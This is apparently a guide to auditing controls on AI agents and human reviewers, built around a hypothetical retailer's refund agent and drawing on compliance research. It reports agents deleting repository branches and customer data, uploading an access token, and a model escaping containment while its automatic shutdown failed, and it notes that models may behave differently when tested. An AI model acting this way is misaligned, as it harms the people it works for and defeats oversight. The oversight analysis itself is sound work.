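| The typical decision takes 8 seconds | Nobody can read an order and a customer's history that fast | The reviewer reads the order before opening the request | When the reviewer's account opened the order |
| One reviewer decided 300 requests in a day | That leaves 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day | Several people shared a login to clear a backlog | The staff schedule |
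| The screen shows only the amount and the agent's reason | The reviewer can't tell whether the order qualifies | The reviewer looks the order up in another system | Access records from that system |
| A manager must agree to every rejection | Reviewers may approve refunds to avoid an argument | A second opinion protects customers from unfair refusals | How often the manager says no, and to whom |

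Time per decision is the easiest thing to measure, but it is also easy to overrate. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny agents' requests, half of which were unsafe. Twenty volunteers used each of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 23.4 seconds |
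| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 33.2 seconds |

The people who took longest did not make the fewest mistakes. However, the difference between the last two screens is uncertain, and after statistical adjustment the data are compatible with no difference. The benefit of giving reviewers more information is clearer, although it also slightly reduced approvals of legitimate requests, from 91.7% with the simplest screen to 85.8% with the last.

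In one of the study's scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, but the agent copied the raw invoices into that file several steps earlier. A reviewer who sees only the final request can't know this, however carefully they read it.

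Poor information also causes problems outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traced 105 of 290 reported problems partly to user review. In 80 cases, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. The auditor should therefore try to judge ten refunds from the reviewer's screen. If the auditor can't judge them, the reviewer probably can't either.

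Users push back when they have something they can judge. According to Anthropic, the same users reject 3% of permission prompts and 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of the rejected plans may only mean the user wanted a different design, but the rejections suggest that people don't approve everything out of habit.

Logs rarely show whether reviewers have the power to refuse a request, so the auditor should ask how the company judges them. ProPublica reported that Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared cases. If the retailer's reviewers get a similar scorecard, and nobody counts the wrongful refunds they stop, the company is telling them that speed matters more than stopping those refunds.

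### Why an empty incident log is a bad sign

The retailer's agent pays 1.2 million refunds a year. If one in 10,000 goes wrong in a way worth reporting, the log for a year should contain about 120 incidents. If it contains none, it is much more likely that nobody noticed or recorded the problems than that the agent is extraordinarily reliable. The same doubt applies to the identical "no incident" findings in Delve's leaked reports.

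Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehavior. In one entry, an agent deleted branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction. In others, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic adapted entries from the log into examples of what its automated reviewer should block, which is evidence that someone reads the log, though an outsider can't tell how complete it is.

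Research on whistleblowing also suggests that an absence of reports is a bad sign. Accounting professors Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied reports that employees made through the internal hotlines of more than 900 US public companies, on matters including harassment, theft, workplace safety and financial misconduct. Companies with more reports had less legal trouble, as Stubben and Welch explained in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018).

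They compared companies that differed by one standard deviation in their use of the hotline. That is roughly the gap between an average company and one that uses its hotline more than five out of six others do. The more active company had:

- 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 8.9% lower total settlements in the following year
- 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower total settlements over the following three years

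Stubben and Welch think the reports give managers a chance to deal with problems before they become lawsuits. That is plausible, but the study can't show that the reports caused the difference. Companies that used their hotlines more also tended to be more profitable and, in a subsample, better governed. A well-run company might attract more reports and fewer lawsuits even if the reports had no effect on the lawsuits. The data also came from NAVEX, which sells hotline systems and so has an interest in the result.

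For an auditor, very few reports are a mild warning sign whichever explanation is right. The sign is only mild because the difference in lawsuits the next year was about 4%. A company that wants fewer lawsuits does need to know which explanation is right, because ordering employees to file more reports might achieve nothing.

It is unclear how well this applies to agents. The hotline reports came from employees who chose to report what they saw. Customer-service staff and refund reviewers can still report an agent's mistakes, but they may see little of what it does. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) notes that AI monitors already do most of the reviewing of AI research and development, and that less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. If almost nobody is looking, a lack of human reports is weak evidence that the agent is working properly. A large number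 of automated alerts isn't comparable to a large number of hotline reports either, because an engineer can double the alerts by changing a threshold.

The response to an alert is more informative. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes measuring the time from an agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. If the retailer's software flags a suspicious refund within two minutes but someone opens the alert 19 days later, the monitor works but staff are not reviewing its alerts promptly.

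### Exceptions and overrides

If enough people are allowed to depart from a rule, it can stop working while still officially in force. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code's users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Some exceptions look narrower than they are. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python". Since Python is a programming language, that lets the agent run almost any program it can write. Both companies offer automated review as the alternative, so they have a reason to stress these habits. But an auditor can check for such exceptions by reading a settings file.

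For each exception to the refund rule, the auditor should find out who asked for it, who granted it, when it ends and how many refunds it has covered. Suppose the retailer exempted members of its loyalty program from review during a holiday sale, and the exemption is still active in April. If those members receive 600 of the 1,640 large refunds that go through the refund tool, the reviewers see only the other 1,040, even though the written policy still requires a person to approve every large refund.

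A few narrow exceptions with end dates are a good sign, because people who ignore a rule don't bother to ask for permission to break it. Having no exceptions would be slightly odd for a rule that makes some customers wait all weekend, and may mean that staff have found a way around it that leaves no record.

Overrides by senior staff are harder to find because the log may record them as ordinary approvals. If the retailer's head of customer service orders a reviewer to clear the queue, the log might show 140 approvals from the reviewer's account in six minutes late on a Friday afternoon. The auditor can look for such bursts and then ask to see the messages sent around the same time. Even if an outage had left a backlog of simple cases, six minutes is not long enough to review 140 of them.

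The auditor should also look up the 49 rejected requests in the ledger. If 20 of those customers received the money within two weeks, perhaps as a bulk credit or several gift cards, the rejections only delayed their payments. Some customers may have sent a missing receipt, which should then be in the file. If the file contains only a note that a manager called, the manager is the one who decides on refunds.

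### What happened after a breach

A breach should lead to a change in what the agent can do, because disciplining an agent is pointless. Replit, for example, separated its development and live databases after its agent deleted a customer's data. The auditor can pick three known breaches and follow each one through the tickets, settings and ledger to see whether anyone recovered the money or disconnected the tool. If the retailer only added a reminder to the agent's instructions each time, a similar breach will probably happen again.

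People can face consequences too. If the company reprimanded a reviewer for missing one bad refund but praised the fast response times of the manager who had the queue cleared, the other reviewers will have learned that speed matters more than careful review. Disciplinary files are usually confidential, but the company can often say how many cases there were and how senior the people involved were. Having no cases could mean that nobody broke the rule, but that is hard to believe if the auditor has just found 360 large refunds that bypassed it.

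### Whether the control ever got in the way

Reviewers can also check whether the control has ever delayed or stopped something the business wanted. A control that changes behavior will eventually make someone lose a sale or miss a deadline, and that person usually complains in writing.

In an example from OpenAI's internal use, Trębacz and colleagues counted 720 actions that went to the automated reviewer, which denied seven. After four denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. The share of denials is small, but someone can look up each denied action and judge whether stopping it was right.

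At the retailer, the best evidence might be an email chain in which the sales team asks to connect the bulk-credit tool before a holiday weekend, and the rule's owner refuses until the tool has an approval step. The emails should be dated, and the tool's settings should show that it was connected late. Most of the ethics staff Ali and colleagues interviewed had no power to impose such a delay.

A control that has never stopped anything may still work, because managers might not propose what they expect its owner to refuse. If so, someone should be able to name a plan they dropped or changed because of it. If the control is only three months old, there may be only one example, such as a postponed promotion.

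## Testing controls by triggering them

The retailer's records show that its reviewers rejected 49 of 1,640 refund requests, but not how many of the other 1,591 they should have rejected. The auditor can reopen a sample of the approved requests, but usually has no more information about them than the reviewer had, so a customer who fooled the reviewer about a broken refrigerator will probably fool the auditor too.

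A *seeded test* avoids this problem. The auditor places a known but harmless violation in the normal flow of work to see whether a control catches it. For example, the auditor could invent a customer who requests a $900 refund for a television that never came back to the warehouse. The auditor knows the right response in advance, so if the reviewer approves the refund, nobody has to argue about whether it was proper.

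Seeded tests also help with controls that people rarely use. If the retailer has never had to stop its agent in an emergency, its records can't show whether the stop button works.

Anthropic ran a seeded test by inserting a dangerous command into its testers' permission prompts. Researchers and inspectors in other fields have used this method for longer.

### Reports to company hotlines

US law in effect requires public companies to let employees report accounting misconduct anonymously, and most do so through a hotline. To test these hotlines, Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, sent four made-up concerns about financial manipulation, bribery, harassment and discrimination to nearly 250 companies. A fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line or an email address that bounced. About 10% did not respond in time.

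An earlier version of the paper, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), describes some of the obstacles. One company's "anonymous" hotline accepted email only from identifiable company accounts. At another company, the employee who answered the phone said it was the wrong number, then used caller ID to call back and offer to take an anonymous report. An auditor probably wouldn't find either fault by reading a code of conduct.

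About nine in ten companies answered within two weeks, a better result than some critics expected. One attorney had said that many employers create hotlines to protect themselves from liability and never follow up. A seeded test can show that a doubted control works, as well as reveal one that doesn't.

The study has three main limits:

- Soltes drew the sample from large and midsized listed companies, which probably have better hotlines than small ones.
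- Nineteen companies couldn't be checked for obstacles, in some cases because they kept the contact details behind a login.
- A prompt reply does not mean that anyone investigated.

The third limit matters most to an auditor. Soltes quotes an audit manager at the security company ADT, whose hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year. Before 2014, nobody investigated them adequately. One scheme, which callers reported more than seven times over two years, cost the company over $100,000. The manager thought a proper investigation of the first report might have kept the loss to $7,000.

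The bribery question shows why a tester needs to decide on the right answer before running the test. The question was whether a company should let a city council member use its parking lot for his child's school. Forty-six companies answered without asking for more details, and they split almost evenly between yes and no. One saw a chance to be a good steward to the community, while another said its anti-corruption policy specifically prohibited the favor. Both hotlines worked, since they answered promptly, but the test can't establish which companies gave bad advice.

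### Requests for anonymous companies

A shell company has no real business, and criminals can use one to hide who owns their money. International rules require authorities to be able to trace each shell company to its owner. In practice, this depends on whether the firms that sell shell companies ask customers for identification.

For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 requests to 3,773 of these firms in 182 countries. In 48% of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it did not ask for any. Firms in tax havens were more likely to follow the rules than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain, so an auditor who relied on reputation would have started with the more compliant firms.

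The researchers varied the emails at random. Some customers came from low-risk countries, others showed signs of corruption or terrorist financing, and some mentioned the identification rule. In the mostly non-US sample, 8.7% of attempts with the standard email produced an offer that required no identification. The figure was 9.0% when the customer mentioned the rule. Forgetting the rule was apparently not the firms' main problem, so a reminder would probably have achieved little.

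Many firms never replied, which made the results harder to interpret, because a firm that ignores a suspicious customer might be following the rule. To check, Findley and colleagues sent a harmless inquiry to the firms that had not answered any of their emails. The vast majority ignored that too, so caution did not explain their silence. Counting the non-replies lowers the share of firms that asked for no identification from 22% of replies to about 9% of all attempts.

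A decade later, after many countries had tightened their rules, some of the same researchers repeated the test with more than 5,400 new requests. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the share of requests that led to an offer without identification went from 8.7% to 10%. The small increase may mean nothing, because the two rounds used different pools of firms, but the results give little reason to think the stricter rules had made anonymous companies harder to get.

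Both rounds measured offers. Some firms that asked for nothing in an email might have wanted a passport before completing the sale.

### Fake weapons at airports

Airports use two kinds of seeded test. In a covert test, an undercover tester tries to carry a mock weapon or explosive through a checkpoint. ABC News reported in June 2015 that testers from the US Department of Homeland Security succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. Allowing for chance, that implies checkpoints fail at least 88% of tests of this kind. The department classified the details, so outsiders can't tell how hard the items were to find. The testers may also have known more about screening procedures than most smugglers do.

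The second kind is threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and a screener who notices it presses a button. The software then reveals that the threat was fake. An airport can repeat this very often at little cost, and screeners learn from the feedback. However, it tests only how well they read the screen, because nobody has to open a bag or call the police.

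The retailer's auditor has a similar choice. Placing improper requests directly in the review queue lets the auditor test the reviewers many times. Writing to the agent as a customer also tests the agent and the payment software, but it takes longer, and if the agent refuses the request, the auditor learns nothing about the reviewers. It makes sense to put most of the tests in the queue and run a few from start to finish.

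### How to seed violations in an agent's work

The auditor could test the refund rule in six steps:

1. **Choose violations from the written rules.** The retailer's refund policy might prohibit paying for goods that the customer never returned, or paying twice for one order. Past incidents are another good source. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company built new evaluations from failures it had seen in internal use of a model.
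2. **Make them harmless and reversible.** The invented customers' refunds go to an account that the retailer owns. A payments engineer has a list of the test orders and cancels any approved refund at the end of the day.
3. **Fix the pass criterion in writing.** A reviewer passes by refusing the refund, or by asking for proof that the invented customer can't supply, before the money leaves. If someone approves the refund and reverses it the next day, the control failed. Requests that nobody opens within three working days go in a separate category, because silence is not a refusal.
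4. **Tell only those who must know.** These are probably the finance director, the payments engineer and a lawyer. The head of customer service, who can order reviewers to clear the queue, should not know the dates. If the vendor has to give permission, the auditor can ask for a period of two months.
5. **Spread the tests across shifts and routes.** The auditor picks the times at random and includes nights, weekends and the Friday afternoon rush. Nothing outside the agent blocks a payment through the bulk-credit tool, so one test is enough to demonstrate that gap.
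6. **Follow each alert to the action taken.** When a reviewer stops a request, the auditor checks whether anyone told the vendor that its agent had recommended an improper refund, and whether anyone looked for similar ones.

The auditor and the finance director should also agree beforehand on what result would be good enough, such as reviewers stopping at least 80% of the improper requests. If they wait until the results are in, the director may decide that whatever the reviewers achieved was acceptable.

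### What 60 seeded requests can show

The auditor places 60 improper requests in the queue, and the reviewers stop 24 of them, or 40%. With only 60 requests, the true rate is uncertain, and its 95% Wilson interval runs from about 29% to 53%. The control has clearly failed the agreed standard of 80%, and more tests would not change that conclusion.

The approval step covers only 82% of large refunds. If improper refunds are spread evenly across the routes, the control stops about a third of them (0.82 × 0.40). Replacing the 40% with the ends of its interval gives a range of about 24% to 43%.

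The test also helps interpret the 3% rejection rate, which by itself was consistent with either perfect or useless reviewers. Suppose the auditor reads the 49 rejected requests and finds that 41 were improper. If the reviewers catch 40% of improper requests, the queue contained about 41/0.40, or 103, and the retailer paid about 62 of them. Given the interval around the catch rate, the number paid could be anywhere from about 36 to 100, and even 36 would be worth a manager's attention.

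Splitting the results into groups can show where the control is failing. Suppose reviewers stopped 20 of 36 requests during weekday hours, but only 4 of 24 on nights and weekends. The intervals for the two groups are about 40% to 70% and 7% to 36%. They don't overlap, so the difference is probably real. The retailer could start by looking at who reviews requests on nights and weekends.

A clean result needs a different calculation. If a control fails at a rate p, and the tests are independent, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

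**upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n**

| Tests, all passed | Highest failure rate the result allows | Approximation, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 5.1% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

An auditor who wants to rule out a failure rate of 5% with 95% confidence needs 59 clean tests. With only ten tests, reviewers who miss one improper request in five would still pass all of them about 11% of the time.

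If one test fails, the auditor needs 93 tests in total, with no other failure, to rule out the same 5% failure rate. The auditor should choose the number of tests before starting, because adding tests until the result looks good makes a bad control more likely to pass.

These formulas assume that the tests are independent. If an auditor sends 59 copies of the same request to one reviewer on a quiet day, the result is closer to one test than to 59. For an automatic limit in software, the auditor learns more by testing each route and each configuration once than by repeating one test 59 times.

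Seeded tests can't prove that people are extremely reliable. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 would take almost 3,000 clean tests. At about 20 minutes each, that would be nearly six months of full-time work for the auditor. If the retailer needs that level of protection, it should probably move the rule into the payment software.

### Stop drills

A stop drill is a seeded test of the stop mechanism. The auditor starts a harmless job, orders someone to stop it, and measures how long the agent keeps acting after the order. The time of the last action should come from a separate record, such as the payment ledger, because payments already in progress may go through after the agent's screen has frozen.

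In September 2026, a monitoring system at OpenAI detected that a model had made contact outside its restricted environment. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. The retailer's agent makes about 140 refunds an hour, so a similar delay would let it issue about 350.

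Two months later, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it. OpenAI says model output also stops if the system itself goes down. An auditor could test the first claim by stopping jobs at random times, and a single stop that took 50 seconds would disprove it. The auditor could then test the second claim by switching off the system in a safe setting.

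The auditor would first have to decide when to start timing. OpenAI counts from the decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), counts from when the system receives the stop order. If a manager decides at 2:00 and spends ten minutes finding someone with the right login, the system could miss OpenAI's standard by a wide margin and still meet the one in the news report.

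Most of the delay may come before the decision. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaced concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, teams that couldn't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes were expected to pause the activity. If both steps took the full time, the 35 seconds would come after an hour's delay. A useful drill therefore starts with a seeded alert and includes the people who have to respond to it.

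According to 凤凰网, the system behind the 35-second claim covered all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, but the services OpenAI sells to customers had separate arrangements. A company that rents an agent built on an OpenAI model therefore can't cite the claim for its own agent. The retailer needs to run its own drills, preferably including one at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, when the only person who answers the phone may not have permission to stop the agent.

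### Harm, trust and realism

Tests can harm people who never agreed to take part. Soltes's university lawyers worried about fraudulent misrepresentation, so he phrased the concerns as questions about things that might happen. This made companies unlikely to begin a costly investigation. He also agreed not to publish the companies' names. The retailer can authorize tests of its own staff, which reduces the legal difficulty, but 60 fake requests still take about five hours of review time while real customers wait. Some violations are too dangerous to try on a live system even once. An auditor who wants to know whether an agent can delete the customer database should test this on a copy.

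Reviewers may resent the tests, especially if the retailer uses them to decide whom to punish. Each reviewer also gets too few test requests to be judged individually. If five reviewers each get 12 of the 60 requests, and all have a true catch rate of 40%, one might stop three and another seven by chance. The retailer can tell staff that tests take place without giving the dates, and report results by shift instead of by name. A warning will probably make reviewers more careful for a while, which is a good reason to keep testing after the auditor leaves.

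Making the tests realistic is harder. Compliance officers told Soltes that his first drafts were too precise and well formatted to pass for real hotline reports, so he made them more casual. Seeded requests that are absurdly easy to spot will make the reviewers look better than they are, and it is unfair to include requests that no reviewer could detect from the available information. The auditor can ask a former refund reviewer to try to tell the seeded requests from real improper ones in a mixed set.

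The number of tests can also affect the result, because people are worse at finding things they rarely see. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in *Nature* in 2005 that volunteers searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If about 103 of the retailer's 1,640 requests are already improper, adding 60 test requests raises the share from about 6% to just under 10%, which is probably a small distortion. If real violations were one in 10,000, the same 60 tests would make violations far more common than reviewers are used to, and the auditor should spread the tests over a much longer period.

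Staff can also learn to recognize the tests, for example if all the invented customers opened their accounts last month. If reviewers stopped 5 of the first 20 seeded requests and 12 of the last 20, while their rejections of real requests stayed the same, they may have learned what the auditor's requests look like. Findley and colleagues left at least three months between approaches to the same firm to reduce the chance of detection. The retailer's auditor can vary the invented customers and hold back some types of violation for the next round. Learning from the tests is useful if it helps reviewers catch real fraud, and the held-back types are a good way to test whether it does.

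AI models may also behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested, so an agent's good behavior in a test is weaker evidence than a payment limit that holds whatever the agent does.

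## Measuring whether controls change outcomes

Suppose the retailer retrains its reviewers, and in the next round of seeded tests they stop 57 of 60 improper requests. The approval step now operates well, but the retailer may still lose as much money to wrongful refunds as before, perhaps because dishonest customers have started asking for $480 instead of $900. That would be a means-ends gap, in which a company follows a rule that doesn't achieve its purpose. More seeded tests of the approval queue wouldn't reveal this gap, so the auditor has to measure the losses and estimate what they would have been without the control.

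### How strict compliance can miss the goal

Wijen (2014) argued in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* that means-ends gaps are common where outsiders struggle to see what organizations do, work out what causes what, and measure the results. The paper's main example is sustainability standards such as Fairtrade. A shopper can't tell from the fruit in a supermarket whether the grower polluted a river or exploited workers.

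Because companies can easily pretend to comply under these conditions, standard setters write detailed, uniform rules, attach strong rewards and penalties, and teach everyone the same "best practices". These measures make cheating harder, but the problems are hard to understand and the best solution differs from place to place. Uniform rules will suit some places badly and prevent people with local knowledge from doing something better. Closing the policy-practice gap can therefore widen the means-ends gap.

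Solving one problem can create another, which Wijen calls a "waterbed effect". Many standards ban child labor, for example, but some small farmers told critics of Fairtrade that enforcing the ban could reduce a family's income, and with it the children's chances of going to school. Wijen suggests that in a very poor region, it might work better to limit children's hours and tasks and make the employer provide schooling.

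The paper is theoretical and uses examples to illustrate its claim, not to test it. Wijen and Flowers (2023) later narrowed that claim. They argue that strict standards work when an issue is easy to understand, or when the difficulty lies in how people interpret it and act on it, but are counterproductive when the issue itself is complex, varied and changing.

By that reasoning, a strict limit suits the retailer's ban on refunding the same order twice, because following the rule almost guarantees the result. A strict limit would be riskier for an agent that decides which customers in financial trouble get more time to pay. If the agent must get the same three documents from every customer, it could follow the rule and still turn away the people in the worst trouble, who may have lost their paperwork. The auditor should put more effort into measuring outcomes for the second agent.

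### What is easier and harder to see with agents

Agents are easier to study than firms in some ways. Software can record every action an agent takes through its tools. An auditor can also give a copy of the agent the same case 50 times, with and without a control, but can't rerun a refinery's year with a different plant manager.

A vendor can replace the model overnight, so comparing results from March and May may mean comparing two different agents. Logs also often omit the most important facts. A log may show exactly when the agent paid $900 for a refrigerator, but not that the refrigerator was broken.

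### Compliance programs and their results

Few studies have linked compliance structures to results, and the best evidence comes from research on workplace diversity programs. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) studied 708 private US workplaces from 1971 to 2002. They asked each employer when, if ever, it had adopted each of seven kinds of diversity program, then compared the answers with the workforce figures that employers must report to the government each year. They measured outcomes by the share of managers who were white women, black women or black men.

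The table shows five of the programs. The first figure in each pair is the average share of managers when employers adopted the program, and the second is the estimated share with the program in place.

| Program | Workplaces using it in 2002 | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | 19% | 23.0% → 26.2% | 1.4% → 1.8% | 2.0% → 2.2% |
| Full-time diversity staff | 11% | 15.7% → 17.1% | 1.4% → 1.6% | 2.1% → 2.4% |
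| Affirmative action plan | 63% | 13.2% → 14.2% | 1.7% → 1.7% | 2.4% → 2.5% |
| Diversity training | 39% | 19.4% → 19.4% | 1.7% → 1.6% | 2.2% → 2.3% |
| Diversity ratings in managers' evaluations | 19% | 16.0% → 16.8% | 1.7% → 1.7% | 2.4% → 2.2% |

The first three programs, which make a particular person or group responsible for progress, did better than training or evaluations. Training was twice as common as committees but had little effect. Training and evaluations worked somewhat better in workplaces that had also assigned responsibility. Even the best programs had modest effects. Committees raised the share of black women by almost 30%, but only from 1.4% to 1.8%.

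The main weakness, as in the Clean Air Act study, is that employers chose their own programs. Kalev and colleagues compared each workplace with itself over time, which accounts for lasting differences between employers but not for changes such as a new chief executive. The data also group nearly all managers together, so they can't show whether anyone reached the top jobs.

Two of the same researchers, Kalev and Dobbin, later followed more than 800 firms in *How Firms Turn Middle Managers into Diversity Leaders*. They found that "paper" policies often had adverse effects, while task forces, mentoring and recruitment led by managers worked well.

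Ethics programs did worse in a 2002 study in the *Journal of Business Ethics* by Marie McKendall, Beverly DeMarr and Catherine Jones-Rikkers. They compared the ethics programs of roughly a hundred large US companies with the companies' violations of workplace safety law, and found no sign that the programs prevented violations. US sentencing guidelines can greatly reduce a company's fine if it has an effective compliance program, which makes sense only if such programs do prevent violations. Violations were more common at companies with declining profits, and a further analysis suggested that some companies might use ethics programs as window dressing.

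The study's main weakness is a poor match between the programs and the outcome. A code of ethics that deals mostly with bribery and conflicts of interest won't lead a company to put a guard on a dangerous machine. Violation counts also depend on where inspectors go.

Parker and Nielsen (2006), in *Do Businesses Take Compliance Systems Seriously?*, surveyed 999 of Australia's largest businesses about their systems for obeying competition and consumer law. They measured how fully the businesses had put these systems in place and found the effort "partial, symbolic and half-hearted" on the whole. Businesses that had faced enforcement by the national regulator had done more. In earlier interviews, lawyers said cost-conscious clients usually wanted some training sessions but no thorough evaluation of how the business was run.

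The survey measured implementation and not breaches of the law, which is a weakness for an auditor interested in results. Breaches would have been hard to count. In 2003–04, the regulator received 48,724 complaints and inquiries, investigated 634 and took 20 to court, so a company's court record would have been a poor measure of how often it broke the law.

In a 2017 *MIS Quarterly* paper, Corey Angst, Emily Block, John D'Arcy and Ken Kelley studied more than 5,000 US hospitals and 938 data breaches between 2005 and 2013. They used a statistical model to divide the hospitals into symbolic and substantive adopters of information technology practices. They found that buying more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches. The technology was less effective at symbolic adopters, and even where hospitals built security into their routines, the benefits took time to appear.

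However, the researchers inferred which hospitals were symbolic adopters from characteristics such as size, age and ownership, without directly observing whether hospitals used their security systems. Some of these characteristics could affect breaches in other ways. For example, a small hospital may have nobody on duty at night to notice an attack, even if its managers take security seriously. Hospitals with better security may also discover more of their breaches, which would make the technology look less useful than it is.

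The finding about responsibility probably applies to agents too, because somebody still has to notice that the approval step isn't working and have the power to fix it. The poor results for training apply, if at all, to the people who supervise agents. They don't show whether an instruction changes what a model does, but the auditor can test that directly.

### Counting activity instead of results

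Companies often measure their controls by how much activity they produce. Hui Chen, a former compliance adviser to the US Justice Department, and Eugene Soltes criticized this habit in *Harvard Business Review* in 2018. One measure they criticized was the completion rate for training. If 95% of employees finish a course, the company still doesn't know whether they learned anything. Chen and Soltes would tie each measure to the purpose of the activity. For training, that means testing what employees know before and after the course and checking whether they behave differently. Chen and Soltes also distinguish evidence that protects a company legally from evidence that a program works. An employee's signature under the code of conduct may help in court even if the employee never read the code.

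The retailer could replace its own measures in the same way:

| Easy to count | Closer to the purpose |
|---|---|
| Reviewers who completed fraud training | Improper requests they stop before and after the training |
| Large refunds that a person approved | Improper refunds paid, whatever their size |
| Alerts about suspicious refunds | Money recovered or kept because of an alert |
| Agents covered by the refund policy | Losses per 1,000 refunds with the policy and without it |

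Few companies publish anything like the second column. In *Testing Compliance*, Garrett and Mitchell (2020) found that almost all Fortune 100 companies described an extensive compliance program, but few disclosed any systematic attempt to assess its effects. Some may have run tests and kept the results private.

Garrett and Mitchell think companies have good reasons not to test whether their compliance programs work. A test that reveals misconduct creates a record that regulators and plaintiffs can use against them. It may also show that the compliance department spent its budget on something useless. Regulators who imposed a program have similar reasons not to find out whether it failed.

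Even when someone assesses a program, outsiders may never see the results. Siemens pleaded guilty in a large foreign bribery case in 2008, and monitors spent four years examining its new compliance program. When reporters later asked for the monitors' reports, the Justice Department opposed their release, arguing in part that they would give competitors a "free roadmap" to an effective program.

An auditor who asks the retailer for outcome data may therefore find that nobody has collected any. There are three main ways to produce it.

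### Replaying past cases with the control off

The most direct method is to run the agent on past cases with and without the control. Suppose a retailer tells its agent never to refund the same order twice. To test whether this instruction has any effect, an auditor collects 200 past requests for a second refund and gives them to a copy of the agent that can't move real money. The auditor runs each request five times with the instruction and five times without it, because the agent may not make the same choice every time.

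Suppose the agent pays 35 of the 1,000 requests with the instruction and 40 without it. The difference is small enough to be chance. The model apparently checks for earlier refunds anyway, so the instruction adds little. An auditor who had seen only the runs with the instruction would have seen 96.5% compliance and might have credited the instruction. If the agent had paid 400 requests without the instruction, the same 35 would be good evidence that the instruction works.

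A replay is convincing only if the copy uses the same model, tools and settings as the live agent, and the right answers come from an independent source, such as the ledger. Conversations are harder to replay than single decisions because a recorded customer can't react when the agent asks a new question. The auditor can choose cases that the agent decides immediately, or have someone play the customer.

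A replay also misses deterrence. Some people may never fraudulently request a $900 refund because they know a person checks large payments. They don't appear in the old cases, so the replay would understate what the approval step achieves.

Counting the improper refund requests that reviewers rejected may overstate the control's effect. The agent might propose fewer bad refunds if it didn't expect a person to catch its mistakes, and some rejected customers may get the money later by another route.

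### Introducing a control in stages

If the control is new, the retailer can switch it on in a few places at a time. With 12 sales regions, it could add the approval step in two randomly chosen regions each month. During the six months, the auditor compares regions that have the step with those that don't have it yet.

This solves the problem of a vendor changing the model. If a new model arrives in April, every region gets it at the same time, so the change should affect both sides of the comparison.

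Drawing lots matters because managers would otherwise probably start with the regions that had just had the most fraud. Fraud often falls after an unusually bad month even if nobody does anything, and that fall would be wrongly credited to the approval step.

An auditor who arrives later can sometimes use a staged introduction that happened by accident. Kalev and colleagues did something similar when they repeated their analysis using only workplaces that adopted a given program at some point. The apparent effects remained much the same, which suggests they didn't come from differences between employers that adopt programs and employers that never do. But employers still chose when to start, so the timing wasn't random.

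### Using a comparison group

Suppose the retailer introduced its approval step in half its regions, and the auditor has figures for improper refunds paid per 1,000 large refunds.

| | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions that introduced the approval step | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Other regions | 31 | 29 | 2 |

It would be a mistake to credit the approval step with the whole fall of 10. Improper refunds also fell by 2 where nothing changed, perhaps because the holiday season had ended. The estimate subtracts that fall:

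**effect = (30 − 20) − (31 − 29) = 8 fewer improper refunds per 1,000**

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The two groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without the approval step, the rate in the first group would have changed by the same amount as the rate in the second. Here, that means it would have fallen from 30 to 28.

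The auditor can't prove this assumption, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the control, but can check how believable it is by looking at earlier months. If the two groups rose and fell together for a year beforehand, it is reasonable to expect they would have kept doing so. If the first group was already falling by 4 a month, the estimate of 8 is unreliable. Kalev and colleagues ran a related check, looking for changes two and three years before each program began. Most of these tests found no significant effect, which makes it less likely that something else had started the improvement.

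The comparison group also has to be unaffected by the control. Some dishonest customers may respond to the approval step by moving their claims to the other regions, which would raise the rate there. If that rate fell to 29 but would have fallen to 27 without the moved claims, the correct comparison would be a fall of 10 against a fall of 4, and the effect would be 6.

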